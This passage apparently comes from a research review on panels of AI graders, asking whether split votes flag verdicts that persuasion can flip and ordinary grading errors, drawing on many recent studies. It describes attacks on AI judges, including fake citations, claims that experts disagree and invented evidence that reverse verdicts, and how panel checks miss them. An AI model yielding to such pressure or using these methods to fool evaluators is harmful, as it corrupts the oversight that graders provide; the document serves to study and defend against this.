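The effect of a push also depends on the voting rule. If a panel reports the share of graders that would pass the work, raising each grader's chance of voting "pass" by ten points raises that share by ten points on average, whether or not the case is close. If a single "fail" vote is enough to reject the work, a push matters most for work that nearly every grader would pass. With three graders, raising each one's chance of voting "pass" from 45% to 55% increases acceptance from 9% to 17%, but raising it from 85% to 95% increases acceptance from 61% to 86%.

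### When the push itself depends on the case

Research on persuasion suggests that the strength of a push on people varies from case to case, though this section has so far treated it as constant. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) tested how much a source's reputation matters when the arguments are clear or unclear.

Participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100, attributed either to Consumer Reports, a respected product-testing magazine, or to a sales pamphlet from the discount chain Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. The researchers told some participants that their opinions would carry a lot of weight and that the machine would be sold in their area. They told the others that individual opinions were unimportant and that it would be sold elsewhere.

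According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood's (2012) *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, when participants had a reason to care and the arguments were clear, the arguments outweighed a source that pointed the other way. A source that pointed the same way added to their effect. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source affected these participants' opinions directly and also biased what they thought about the arguments. Participants with little reason to care followed the source whether the arguments were strong, weak or mixed.

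In terms of the model, the push on careful readers was larger when the evidence was ambiguous. Close cases would then receive a large push when they need only a small one, so a split would be a better marker than the table suggests. The source pushed careless readers strongly in every case, which is when a split misses the most.

Attention also affected how people treated claims of consensus, which are a common way of attacking AI graders. In an experiment by Peter Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood also describe, students learned that 80% of their peers in a poll of either 10 or 1,000 people supported, or opposed, a new exam. The larger poll swayed students more if they would have to take the exam, but the size of the poll made no difference to those who would not.

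These findings are about people and apply to AI graders only by analogy. Chaiken and Maheswaran's ambiguous message mixed good arguments with bad ones, so it resembles an answer with serious strengths and serious flaws, but not an essay that everyone can see is exactly at the pass mark.

If the size of the push varies for reasons unrelated to closeness, ranking cases by how split the vote is can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one answer has *x* = −0.4, so that 34% of graders pass it. An attacker can add only 0.3 because the graders can easily check the facts, so the verdict holds. Another answer has *x* = −1.5, so that only 7% pass it, but it concerns an obscure subject on which a fake citation adds 2. That verdict flips, although the panel was much less divided.

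A push can also affect some graders more than others. Suppose 10% of a large panel would pass a piece of work, and a fake citation gets a "pass" vote from every grader that doesn't ignore it. If half of the panel ignores it, the share of "pass" votes rises to 55% and the verdict flips. If two-thirds ignore it, the share rises only to 40%. So a panel whose members have different weaknesses can keep its clear verdicts even when an attack works on some of them.

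### Splits that have nothing to do with closeness

In the model, every split comes from random noise around a common impression. Real panels also split because some graders are consistently more lenient than others. Liu and colleagues used pairs of graders to score answers while training another model, and removed the answers on which the two graders strongly disagreed. Across four runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model, this filter removed about a quarter of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score to 99.6% of the removed answers.

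Some of these answers were not close cases. One question asked whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the grading criteria required the answer to say that no one should. The answer said that overriding the child's refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini scored it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek scored it 1.96.

*Autorubric* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked reports by three AI research systems against lists of criteria. In 75% of their 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet. If the two graders were equally strict and disagreed only because of random noise, the disagreements would have gone each way about equally often. Some of the disagreements may still have arisen because the cases were close, since the two graders agreed most often, 83%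 of the time, about the clearly weakest system.

A lenient grader can split a panel on cases that a small push would not flip. Suppose a panel of three has almost no noise, and one grader is 2 units more lenient than the other two. The vote is 2–1 whenever *x* lies between −2 and 0, but a push of 0.5 flips the verdict only when *x* lies between −0.5 and 0. If cases are spread evenly, three-quarters of the splits are false alarms. A grader that guesses also causes false alarms. On a panel with two reliable graders, it splits the vote on half of all clear cases, but a push would still have to move one of the reliable graders to change the verdict.

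Unclear criteria can divide graders even when they agree about the work. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three human examiners and three AI graders agreed was missing a particular legal citation. The rules did not specify the mark for such an answer. One examiner read them strictly, two read them generously, and the three AI graders all settled on a mark in between. The same division appeared in all three disputed marks for that question. A panel of only the AI graders would have been unanimous even though the correct mark was unsettled.

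Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to remove such splits by having a language model clarify the clauses in the criteria on which five AI graders disagreed most. For news summaries, this raised agreement by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect, so the wording of the disputed clauses had caused some of the disagreement. For medical conversations and chat dialogues, the gain did not reach the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance.

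Even for news summaries, the graders came no closer to human experts' scores. In terms of the model, the new wording seems to have reduced the spread among graders without reducing their shared error. Han and Kim did not test persuasion, but if the push stayed the same, the panel would have been about as easy to manipulate as before, with fewer warnings.

Graders can also understand a case in the same way but judge it by different values. Wasserman and Robinson (1980), in *Extra-Legal Influences, Group Processes, and Jury Decision-Making*, point out that jurors may estimate the same probability of guilt but disagree over how much proof a conviction needs, because they accept different risks of convicting an innocent person. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that AI graders often have to apply words such as "harmful" or "novel", which people can legitimately interpret differently.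 If graders hold different views of what is harmful, they will keep splitting however clear the facts are. A fake citation about the facts may not move any of them, but an argument about what counts as harm might move several, and that argument might be sound.

One vote is not enough to tell these causes apart. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that learning anything about a grader itself, such as how often it errs or whether the wording of its instructions affects its decisions, requires either known correct answers or several versions of the instructions. Past votes can still give some clues. If the same grader dissents in the same direction on most split cases, leniency is the likely cause. If one criterion divides the panel on many unrelated answers, the problem is probably the criterion.

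## Direct tests on AI graders

Few experiments relate how AI graders vote to how easily someone can change their verdicts. Dutta and Moharir provide the clearest comparison, with separate flip rates for cases where two graders agreed and cases where they disagreed. Other studies examine whether a single model's confidence predicts its resistance to manipulation, or how models decide contested legal cases.

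### Arguing with GPT-4o

Dutta and Moharir took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two collections of general requests to chatbots. The answers came from older models such as GPT-4, Claude v1 and Llama 13B. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each picked the better answer and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Both ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output.

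Each grader then reassessed the same answers under five conditions. One repeated the original prompt exactly, and another asked the grader to reconsider without suggesting that it was wrong. The other three challenged the verdict by expressing uncertainty without adding evidence (doubt), stating that outside experts disagreed (authority), or giving reasons to prefer the other answer (evidence).

The graders changed 2 of 200 verdicts when given the same prompt again and none when asked neutrally to reconsider. When challenged, they changed 49%. Appeals to authority were the most effective kind of challenge, changing 74% of verdicts. If the three kinds were equally common, the other two, doubt and evidence, changed about 36% on average.

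The graders' confidence scores gave little warning that a verdict would change. Every score was between 70 and 100, and the average before the challenges was 89. Discarding verdicts with confidence below 70 would therefore have removed none, though the scores could still be used to rank the cases. Confidence usually fell only after a grader had changed its verdict.

### How much the split revealed

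The earlier estimates of 26% recall and an AUROC of 0.59 come from flip rates of 75% on the 17 split pairs and 43% on the 83 agreed pairs. A developer who had a person check only the split pairs would therefore miss about three-quarters of the vulnerable verdicts.

The size of the difference is uncertain because only 17 pairs were split. Each pair produced six challenged verdicts if both graders faced all three challenges, but verdicts on the same pair are likely to be related. A 95% confidence interval for the 32-point difference runs from about 9 to 55 points if we cautiously count each pair as one observation, and from about 23 to 41 if we treat all 600 verdicts as independent. Both intervals exclude zero, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

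The split was probably least useful against authority, the strongest challenge. Even if authority flipped every verdict on the split pairs, it must have flipped at least 69% of those on the agreed pairs to reach 74% overall. Split pairs could therefore account for at most 23% of authority's flips. For doubt and evidence, that limit is about 47%. The margin model predicts that the split is less useful against a stronger push. However, Dutta and Moharir did not report flip rates for split and agreed pairs separately by kind of challenge, so these figures are only limits.

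### Corrections among the flips

When two graders choose different answers, a human who prefers one of the answers must disagree with one of the graders. By that human's standard, half of the verdicts on split pairs are therefore wrong before anyone challenges them, and some of the flips correct a wrong verdict.

Dutta and Moharir had human preferences for 86 of the 100 pairs. The graders' first verdicts matched these preferences 68% of the time. Challenges flipped 45% of the matching verdicts and 54% of the others, and 64% of these flips moved away from the human preference. If flips had been unrelated to whether the verdict was right, 68% would have moved away, so the challenges were only slightly better than chance at picking out mistakes.

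Wrong verdicts flipped a little more easily than right ones, and split pairs contain more of them, but this explains little of the difference in flip rates between split and agreed pairs. If 68% of all verdicts were right, and 50% on split pairs, then about 72% were right on agreed pairs. Flip rates of 45% for right verdicts and 54% for wrong ones would then give overall rates of 49% on split pairs and 48% on agreed pairs. The observed rates were 75% and 43%, so disagreement must be connected with vulnerability in some other way.

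The comparison is less clear if a developer cares only about harmful flips. Dutta and Moharir did not report these separately for split and agreed pairs, but we can work out limits. Half of the verdicts on split pairs were wrong, so at most 50 of the 75 percentage points can be corrections, and harmful flips affected between 25% and 50% of the verdicts on these pairs. If the pairs with human preferences are typical, harmful flips must have affected between 27% and 32% of the verdicts on agreed pairs to match the overall figure of 64%.

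If the ratio between the flip rates of right and wrong verdicts were the same in both groups, harmful flips would have affected 34% of verdicts on split pairs and 29% on agreed ones. The AUROC for harmful flips would be only about 0.52. The split would still help predict which verdicts could change, but it would barely help predict which ones would get worse.

Manipulation can correct a wrong verdict, but a developer deciding where to pay for human review may reasonably care more about the verdicts that persuasion would make worse.

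### Changing a verdict without steering it

In the main test, every challenge argued against the verdict the grader had just given. Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which they chose which answer to argue for regardless of the verdict, so about half of the challenges supported it.

Graders changed their verdicts 19% of the time in this version and 32% in the authority version. But they ended up choosing the answer favoured by the challenge in 49.4% of cases, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request to reconsider, so the challenges produced no net shift toward that answer.

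If the neutral request changed nothing, as in the main test, we estimate that about 9% of verdicts moved towards the answer that the challenge favoured and about 11% moved away from it. Graders may have taken any challenge as a sign that their verdict was wrong, even when it supported that verdict.

An attacker who can see the verdict can often reverse it by arguing against it, as in the main test, but one who had to choose a side without seeing the verdict would have gained nothing on average in the second version. The 43% and 75% flip rates come from the main test, so they apply to an attacker who knows the verdict. Dutta and Moharir did not report whether split pairs were also more vulnerable in the second version.

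Some changes were also temporary. When 59 verdicts were challenged three times in a row, 10% differed from the original after a challenge expressing doubt, 39% after one appealing to authority and 19% after one presenting evidence. Altogether, 27 verdicts changed at least once. Whether a case counts as flipped therefore depends partly on when the conversation ends.

### From individual flips to a panel's verdict

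Dutta and Moharir write that combining several graders fails to address the vulnerability, but their experiment did not test this. All of their flip rates are for individual graders, and they acknowledge elsewhere that they leave the effect of such safeguards open.

A split may be a better sign that a panel's verdict is open to manipulation than that an individual grader's is. Suppose an attacker wants answer A to win both votes in a panel of two. If the graders split, A already has one vote, so the attacker has to flip only the other grader, which worked 75% of the time. If both graders chose B, the attacker has to flip both. That would work 18% of the time if the graders flipped independently at the observed 43% rate, and 43% of the time if they always flipped together.

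| If the graders on agreed pairs flip | Success on split pairs | Success on agreed pairs | Share of successes on split pairs | AUROC of a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently | 75% | 18% | 45% | 0.70 |
| always together | 75% | 43% | 26% | 0.59 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same developer, so they may well share weaknesses, which would put them closer to the second row. The calculation also assumes that the grader that already favours A keeps its verdict. There is some reason to doubt this, because graders in the second version of the experiment sometimes dropped an answer after a challenge supported it.

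### A larger and more varied panel

*Jagged Judges* supports the same general conclusion with newer models. It covers nine graders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 tasks, including safety classification and the detection of toxicity and AI-written text. Among signals that take little compute, the strength of the majority in the graders' first verdicts best predicted which verdicts would later change.

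This is important support because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini might have been an unusual pair. But the best of several easily obtained signals can still be weak. The researchers also selected items on which graders were likely to be uncertain. This left fewer clear cases on which to test the value of a strong majority, and it probably raised the flip rates. The result is therefore more informative about ranking borderline cases than about finding them in a normal workload.

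Asking one grader the same question repeatedly may not be a good substitute for asking several. The study measured how often verdicts changed when researchers repeated a prompt, added a random string of characters to it, or swapped the order of two arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts under these harmless variations, the lowest rate of the nine models, but 44% under sustained pressure, the fourth highest. Grok-4.1 showed nearly the opposite pattern. A first challenge changed only about 9% of its verdicts, slightly more than the harmless variations did. These comparisons are between models, so the few verdicts that change on repetition within one model could still be among the easiest to manipulate.

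Vulnerability also varied with the task. When someone claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, the graders changed an average of 71% of their yes-or-no verdicts about whether AI had written a text, but only 25% of those about toxicity. Language models may have less evidence to use when detecting AI writing, which would fit the idea that uncertain verdicts are easier to change. But the tasks differ in many other ways, including how much safety training the models have had on each.

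The marking scale also affected how often graders changed their verdicts. On one set of safety cases, counterarguments changed 18% of verdicts when graders chose between two options and 3% when they used a five-point scale. Telling graders that other reviewers disagreed changed 29% of two-option verdicts and 40% of five-point ones. On the five-point scale, the study generally counted only moves of at least two points as changes. Which cases count as vulnerable therefore depends on how a change is defined as well as on the attack, and a panel's first votes could predict one set of vulnerable cases better than another.

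### What a single model's confidence predicts

If close cases are easier to manipulate, a model should resist persuasion better when it starts out confident. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although its models answered questions instead of grading work. Six models answered 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. GPT-4o then wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer, and each model read up to four rounds of these messages.

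The messages repeated a false claim or supported it with invented evidence, the authority of a source, or an emotional appeal. After each round, the researchers asked the original question separately and recorded the new answer. They didn't rely on the model's reply to the persuader, because the model might politely reject an argument there and still change its answer.

In one set of runs, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The next table compares their initial confidence in answers they changed in the first round and answers they never changed.

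| Model | Answers that never changed | Initial confidence if the answer changed in round one | Initial confidence if it never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 4.20 | 4.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 4.57 | 4.91 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 31% | 4.01 | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 30% | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 17% | 4.22 | 4.55 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9% | 4.36 | 3.96 |

In four of the six models, answers that survived had started with higher confidence, by about a third to half a point. In the other two, they had started with lower confidence, by more than a full point for Qwen 2.5-7B. So a model's stated confidence sometimes predicts resistance, but a developer can't assume it does without testing that model.

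The averages combine questions from three subjects, which may explain part of the reversal. When Qwen 2.5-7B had to state its confidence, it withstood the basic messages on 53% of general-knowledge questions but only 5% of hate-speech questions. If it was also more confident about hate speech, combining the subjects could make confident answers look more vulnerable even if they were less vulnerable within each subject.

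Huang and colleagues also removed the questions most likely to be close, keeping only those for which GPT-4o gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 95%. This filter makes an effect of uncertainty harder to find. On average, the six models withstood the basic messages on 44% of the general-knowledge questions and only 18% of the medical ones, although all the questions had passed the filter. Confidence in one model therefore does not protect the others, and some members of a panel may be open to persuasion on questions that its strongest member finds easy.

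Asking a model to score its confidence can make it more vulnerable. Doing so reduced average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by about 19 percentage points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a score might expose uncertainty that would otherwise not affect the model's answers, or make it harder for the model to keep to an answer. A panel's votes avoid this problem because they don't require asking the graders how sure they are.

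Resistance also depended on the instructions. Telling GPT-4o-mini to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments raised its resistance from 60% to 95% on a test set. The same instruction raised Llama 3.3-70B's resistance only from 13% to 39%. Because the questions were the same, their closeness can't explain the difference. In the margin model's terms, the instruction seems to have reduced the push. But all the arguments in the test were for wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answers would also have scored well.

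### Would the same persuasion work in a single prompt?

In *Jagged Judges* and in the studies by Dutta and Moharir and by Huang and colleagues, researchers let a model answer first and then tried to change its answer in conversation. A grader that reads both sides at once might behave differently, since it has no earlier verdict to defend and no user who appears dissatisfied.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compares two conditions in a way that could separate these effects. In one, a user objects to the model's answer by presenting a different one. In the other, the model receives the question and both answers together and picks the more accurate one. The hypothesis is that models change their answers more easily in conversation. If so, flip rates measured in conversation overstate how often the same arguments would change a grader's verdict when placed inside submitted work. A split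 might then be a better or worse marker for submitted work, depending on whether the drop in flips comes mainly from cases on which graders agreed.

### Close questions of law

Legal cases allow a more direct comparison with the liberation hypothesis, the claim that close evidence frees jurors to follow their sentiments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one human judge had dissented. Models decided each case after reading arguments by stronger or weaker advocates for each side.

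Suttle and Lillis chose these cases because they expected persuasion to matter most where competent experts disagree. On easy questions, they expected a competent judge to find the right answer whatever the advocates argued. Using split votes as a warning sign relies on a similar assumption, but the study can't test it because it has no easy cases for comparison. The study also uses disagreement among human judges, and a question that divides them may not divide a panel of models.

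*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested a much larger set of 500 contested criminal cases, called JuryBench, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. Each case had two versions of the defendant, one that fitted a common stereotype and one that did not. Twenty models then played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views. They chose a verdict with and without a statement from the defendant, who might plead self-defence, express remorse or appeal to the jurors' emotions.

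The statements left 68% to 86% of verdicts at the same level of severity, depending on the model. When the level changed, it often rose, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt or an emotional statement as a performance. Wu also gave 25 of the cases to 12 people without legal training. Their verdicts stayed at the same level of severity 70% of the time, became harsher 17% of the time and became more lenient 13% of the time.

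It is hard to tell how many of these changes came from persuasion. Wu's measure does not subtract the changes that would occur if a model simply decided the same case twice. GPT-5.5, for instance, became more lenient in 8.8% of decisions and harsher in 9.0%, a balance that random variation could also produce. The statements also mixed emotional appeals with legal defences, so some changes may have come from jurors accepting a valid claim of self-defence, which is not manipulation.

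JuryBench gives clearer evidence that a juror's assigned background mattered. In most models, a defendant's statement was more likely to make the verdict less severe when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. But the models had been told that their background might affect their decision and that they should pay special attention to the defendant's statement. The result therefore reflects how models play biased jurors, and may not carry over to a grader told to apply criteria impartially.

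JuryBench does not compare close cases with clear ones. Its cases were meant to be controversial, and only 3 of the 500 produced a unanimous result across all models, jurors and conditions. On average, the most common verdict in a case received 64.5% of the decisions. Some cases were still more divided than others, so a researcher could use the data to test whether statements changed more verdicts in the most divided cases. The researcher would have to rank the cases by how evenly the simulated jurors divided before the statement, because the statement itself could create division.

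### Sympathy and the law

Experiments with human judges can test one extralegal factor at a time. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a war crimes appeal. Some judges read about a remorseful defendant who had worked for reconciliation, and others about one who had mocked the court. The precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal question, supported either upholding or overturning the conviction.

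The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. GPT-4o, run 100 times, was 6 points less likely to do so, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It followed precedent more closely than the judges did, upholding the conviction in 98% of runs when precedent supported it and about 76% when precedent opposed it.

At 98%, sympathy had almost no room to change the outcome, so those runs are weak evidence about close cases. The runs at 76% are a better test, since the model did not always reach the same verdict. Allowing the effect of sympathy to vary with the precedent did not change Posner and Saran's conclusions. However, each combination of defendant and precedent had only 25 runs, all on the same case.

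Other models were less consistent. GPT-4o had read summaries of the longest documents, which may have removed some subtler details about the defendant. When Posner and Saran gave newer models the complete files, Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect at both temperatures they tried, and GPT-4.1 at one of the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a reversed effect at one temperature, and Gemini 3 Pro showed none at either.

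The model's role also mattered. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account as a judge, the effect of precedent disappeared, but its verdicts still did not differ significantly between the two defendants. When they instead asked it to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character made a significant difference, although they describe the direction inconsistently. An AI grader may therefore ignore an irrelevant detail under some instructions but not others.

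In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) varied how much freedom the law gave the judge. Judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages for a car accident. Under a strict rule, the place of the accident settled the question. Under a looser standard, the judge had to find the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both parties lived.

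The 61 human judges chose the legally expected answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. Varying whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic had no significant effect on the human judges or on any of the eight models. Since sympathy did not significantly affect the human judges, the experiment can't show whether models resist an influence that people follow.

A different concern may have influenced the human judges. Kansas law capped damages at $250,000, but the court had put the victim's losses at $750,000. Judges applied the cap less often than the law required, by 8 percentage points under the strict rule and 17 under the looser standard. As with the juries, a concern outside the law seems to have had more influence where the law left more room. But Posner and Saran argue that the standard may have permitted either answer, in which case some of these judges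 were using their discretion rather than departing from the law.

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick also tended to avoid the cap, and both followed the strict rule more reliably than the standard. Of these legal experiments, this result comes closest to showing the jury pattern in AI models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer every time under both the rule and the standard, so neither version of the law was a close case for them. Testing whether sympathy sways such models when they are uncertain would require questions on which their own verdicts vary.

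## How well disagreement predicts ordinary grading errors

Most of the evidence on split votes concerns ordinary errors, the mistakes graders make when nobody is trying to influence them. Researchers can study these with only a panel's votes and a set of trusted answers. Being wrong differs from being easy to sway, but the margin model gives a reason to expect a signal of one to help predict the other, because both should be common when the panel's impression of a case is close to the threshold between verdicts.

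### Nine graders, two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine graders from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each grader read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

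The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. In a simulation where the graders kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel did worse because its graders tended to be wrong about the same cases.

Kohli measured this with the correlation between two graders' errors, which is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases and 0 if their errors are unrelated. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation, *r*, into an effective number of votes for a panel of *k* graders:

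effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Nine graders count as nine votes when *r* is 0 and as one vote when *r* is 1. The average *r* across Kohli's 36 pairs of graders was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. This means the average of the nine votes is about as noisy as the average of two independent ones.

A low number of effective votes doesn't prove that the models share misconceptions, because hard cases make every grader more likely to err. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes the same point about a larger panel on the same kind of task. In one dataset, all 32 graders contradicted the human majority on 38 cases. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case, but differences in difficulty could also produce such clusters. The same problem appears in Kohli's figures for people, where ten labels drawn at random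 from the hundred human ones amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, even though random draws cannot influence each other.

But difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation. Kohli sorted the cases into three groups by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each grader's errors within each group. This roughly preserved the effect of difficulty, but the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

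### How many errors the splits caught

All nine graders agreed on 319 cases, and their verdict was right in 90.9% of them. On the 681 cases with at least one dissenter, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. The next table converts Kohli's results for each level of vote entropy back into votes.

| Vote | Cases | Majority right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 91% | 29 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 79% | 38 |
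| 7–2 | 132 | 63% | 49 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 65% | 51 |
| 5–4 | 116 | 47% | 62 |
| Split among all three labels | 111 | 54% | 51 |

The split cases contain 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%. But they also make up 68% of all cases, so a developer who had people check every split would be checking most of the cases, and checking the same number at random would find about 68% of the errors. Only 37% of the verdicts on split cases were wrong.

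A stricter threshold leaves fewer cases to review but misses more errors. Flagging only cases with at least two dissenters would select half of the cases and catch 76% of the errors. Flagging only those where at most five graders agreed would select 17% of the cases and catch 32% of the errors. Ranking all the cases by vote entropy gives an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 when using only whether the panel split.

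The 29 unanimous errors are few, but independent graders would have made almost none. Kohli estimates that their error rate on unanimous cases would be about 0.02%, compared with the 9.1% observed. In another 22 cases, all nine graders were wrong but split between the two incorrect labels. The split flagged these errors only because the task had three options. If all nine graders are wrong on a pass-or-fail question, they must all have given the same answer, so there is no disagreement to flag the error.

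Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 cases that all nine graders got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample that people disagreed on most, and only 5 came from the third they disagreed on least. On average, 35% of the human labels matched the panel's answer.

### Why a bigger or more varied panel didn't help

Adding graders has little effect once their errors are correlated. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.391, an unlimited number of similar graders would count as only 2.56 votes. Five of Kohli's graders had 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added 0.22. Removing a grader improved the majority's accuracy in six of nine cases.

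Choosing graders from different developers didn't solve the problem of shared errors either. The two pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best grader from each developer, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average set of seven. The best graders made few mistakes on easier cases, so their errors were concentrated on the same hard ones.

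Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to the models reasoning in similar ways and so reaching the same wrong conclusions. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the output changed almost nothing. Giving more accurate graders more weight raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

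The pattern also held beyond sentence pairs, when Kohli had the panel choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a test with known right choices. The panel still had only 1.99 effective votes, and its majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single grader.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two sources of error in rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question several times, its errors varied independently around a typical error for that question, so averaging the answers removes this variation. But the typical errors of different models were correlated, at about 0.65 when the study limited the influence of extreme values, and averaging can't remove the error that models share. Here, too, models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others.

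Using different models can still be better than repeating one model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models solve problems instead of grading answers. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Using different families therefore reduced the correlation, but most of it remained.

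*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether graders of a different design would make errors on different cases. It compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. The researchers took 84 of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, and checked three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), while independent errors would have matched about half the time. All four graders therefore agreed on the wrong answer in at least 74 of the 84 cases.

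The language models also repeated 86.5% of the second decision model's most confident errors. More expensive models from the same developers repeated 95% of Jev's errors, and the original three repeated 97% when told to reason for longer. What counts as an error here is also uncertain, because several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 cases and disagreed with each other on 62 of those.

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

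How often a unanimous vote is wrong depends heavily on the task. Liu measured this error rate for four models from different developers. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured it for one small model, Qwen3-8B, which answered each medical question eight times. In both studies the models were answering questions rather than grading, so the figures are only a guide to how often unanimous graders would be wrong.

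| Task | Who agreed | Share of cases that were unanimous | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | Nine graders | 32% | 9% |
| Competition mathematics (Liu) | Four models | 85% | 0.5% |
| Graduate-level science (Liu) | Four models | about 13% | 23% |
| Broad knowledge, up to ten options (Liu) | Four models | about 48% | 30% |
| Medical exam questions (Wang and colleagues) | One model, eight times | 59% | 13% |
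| Expert medical questions (Wang and colleagues) | One model, eight times | 29% | 79% |

Models that make different mistakes on a mathematics problem usually reach different answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Their wrong answers are more likely to coincide on multiple-choice questions. Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a habit. Liu found that when all four models got a science question wrong in the same way, they had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

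The expert medical questions are an extreme case, since the model was close to guessing on them overall. They show that a developer can't apply the error rate of unanimous panels on one task to a harder one, because the developer can't tell from the votes alone that the second task is harder.

Agreement also means little when nearly every case gets the same label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders often agreed on a set of safety cases because they almost always gave the same verdict, such as "safe". Corrected for chance, their agreement was close to zero and sometimes negative. A panel like this would rarely split, whether or not it could recognise the unsafe cases.

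### What probabilities add to votes

Ba and colleagues tested how well vote entropy predicts grading errors on five sets of cases. They counted the majority verdict as an error if it differed from a human preference, an expert's preference or an answer key, depending on the set. They compared vote entropy with the entropy of the graders' mean probability and with their own score, SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk). The last three columns give each signal's AUROC for detecting errors.

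| Test set | Graders | Majority wrong | Vote entropy | Entropy of the mean | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23% | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19% | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17 | 34% | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37% | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² (chatbot answers) | 5 | 21% | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

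Vote entropy predicted errors moderately well on MMLU's exam questions and barely better than chance on LLMEval². We can calculate from the error rates Ba and colleagues report that the more divided half of the cases contained 79% of the errors on MMLU, 63% on Chatbot Arena and 53% on LLMEval², where chance would give 50%. Vote entropy may work better on MMLU partly because each question has one right answer. Some of the panel's "errors" on Chatbot Arena may be differences of taste, which we have no reason to expect vote entropy to predict.

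The two smallest sets give imprecise results. Each test on LLMEval² used only 40 cases, about 8 of them errors. The AUROC of vote entropy varied widely between the five random divisions of the data, and its true value could easily be 0.6.

Using the graders' probabilities instead of their votes improved AUROC on every set, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.67. SCUR raised it further to 0.70, so more than half of the total improvement came from using probabilities.

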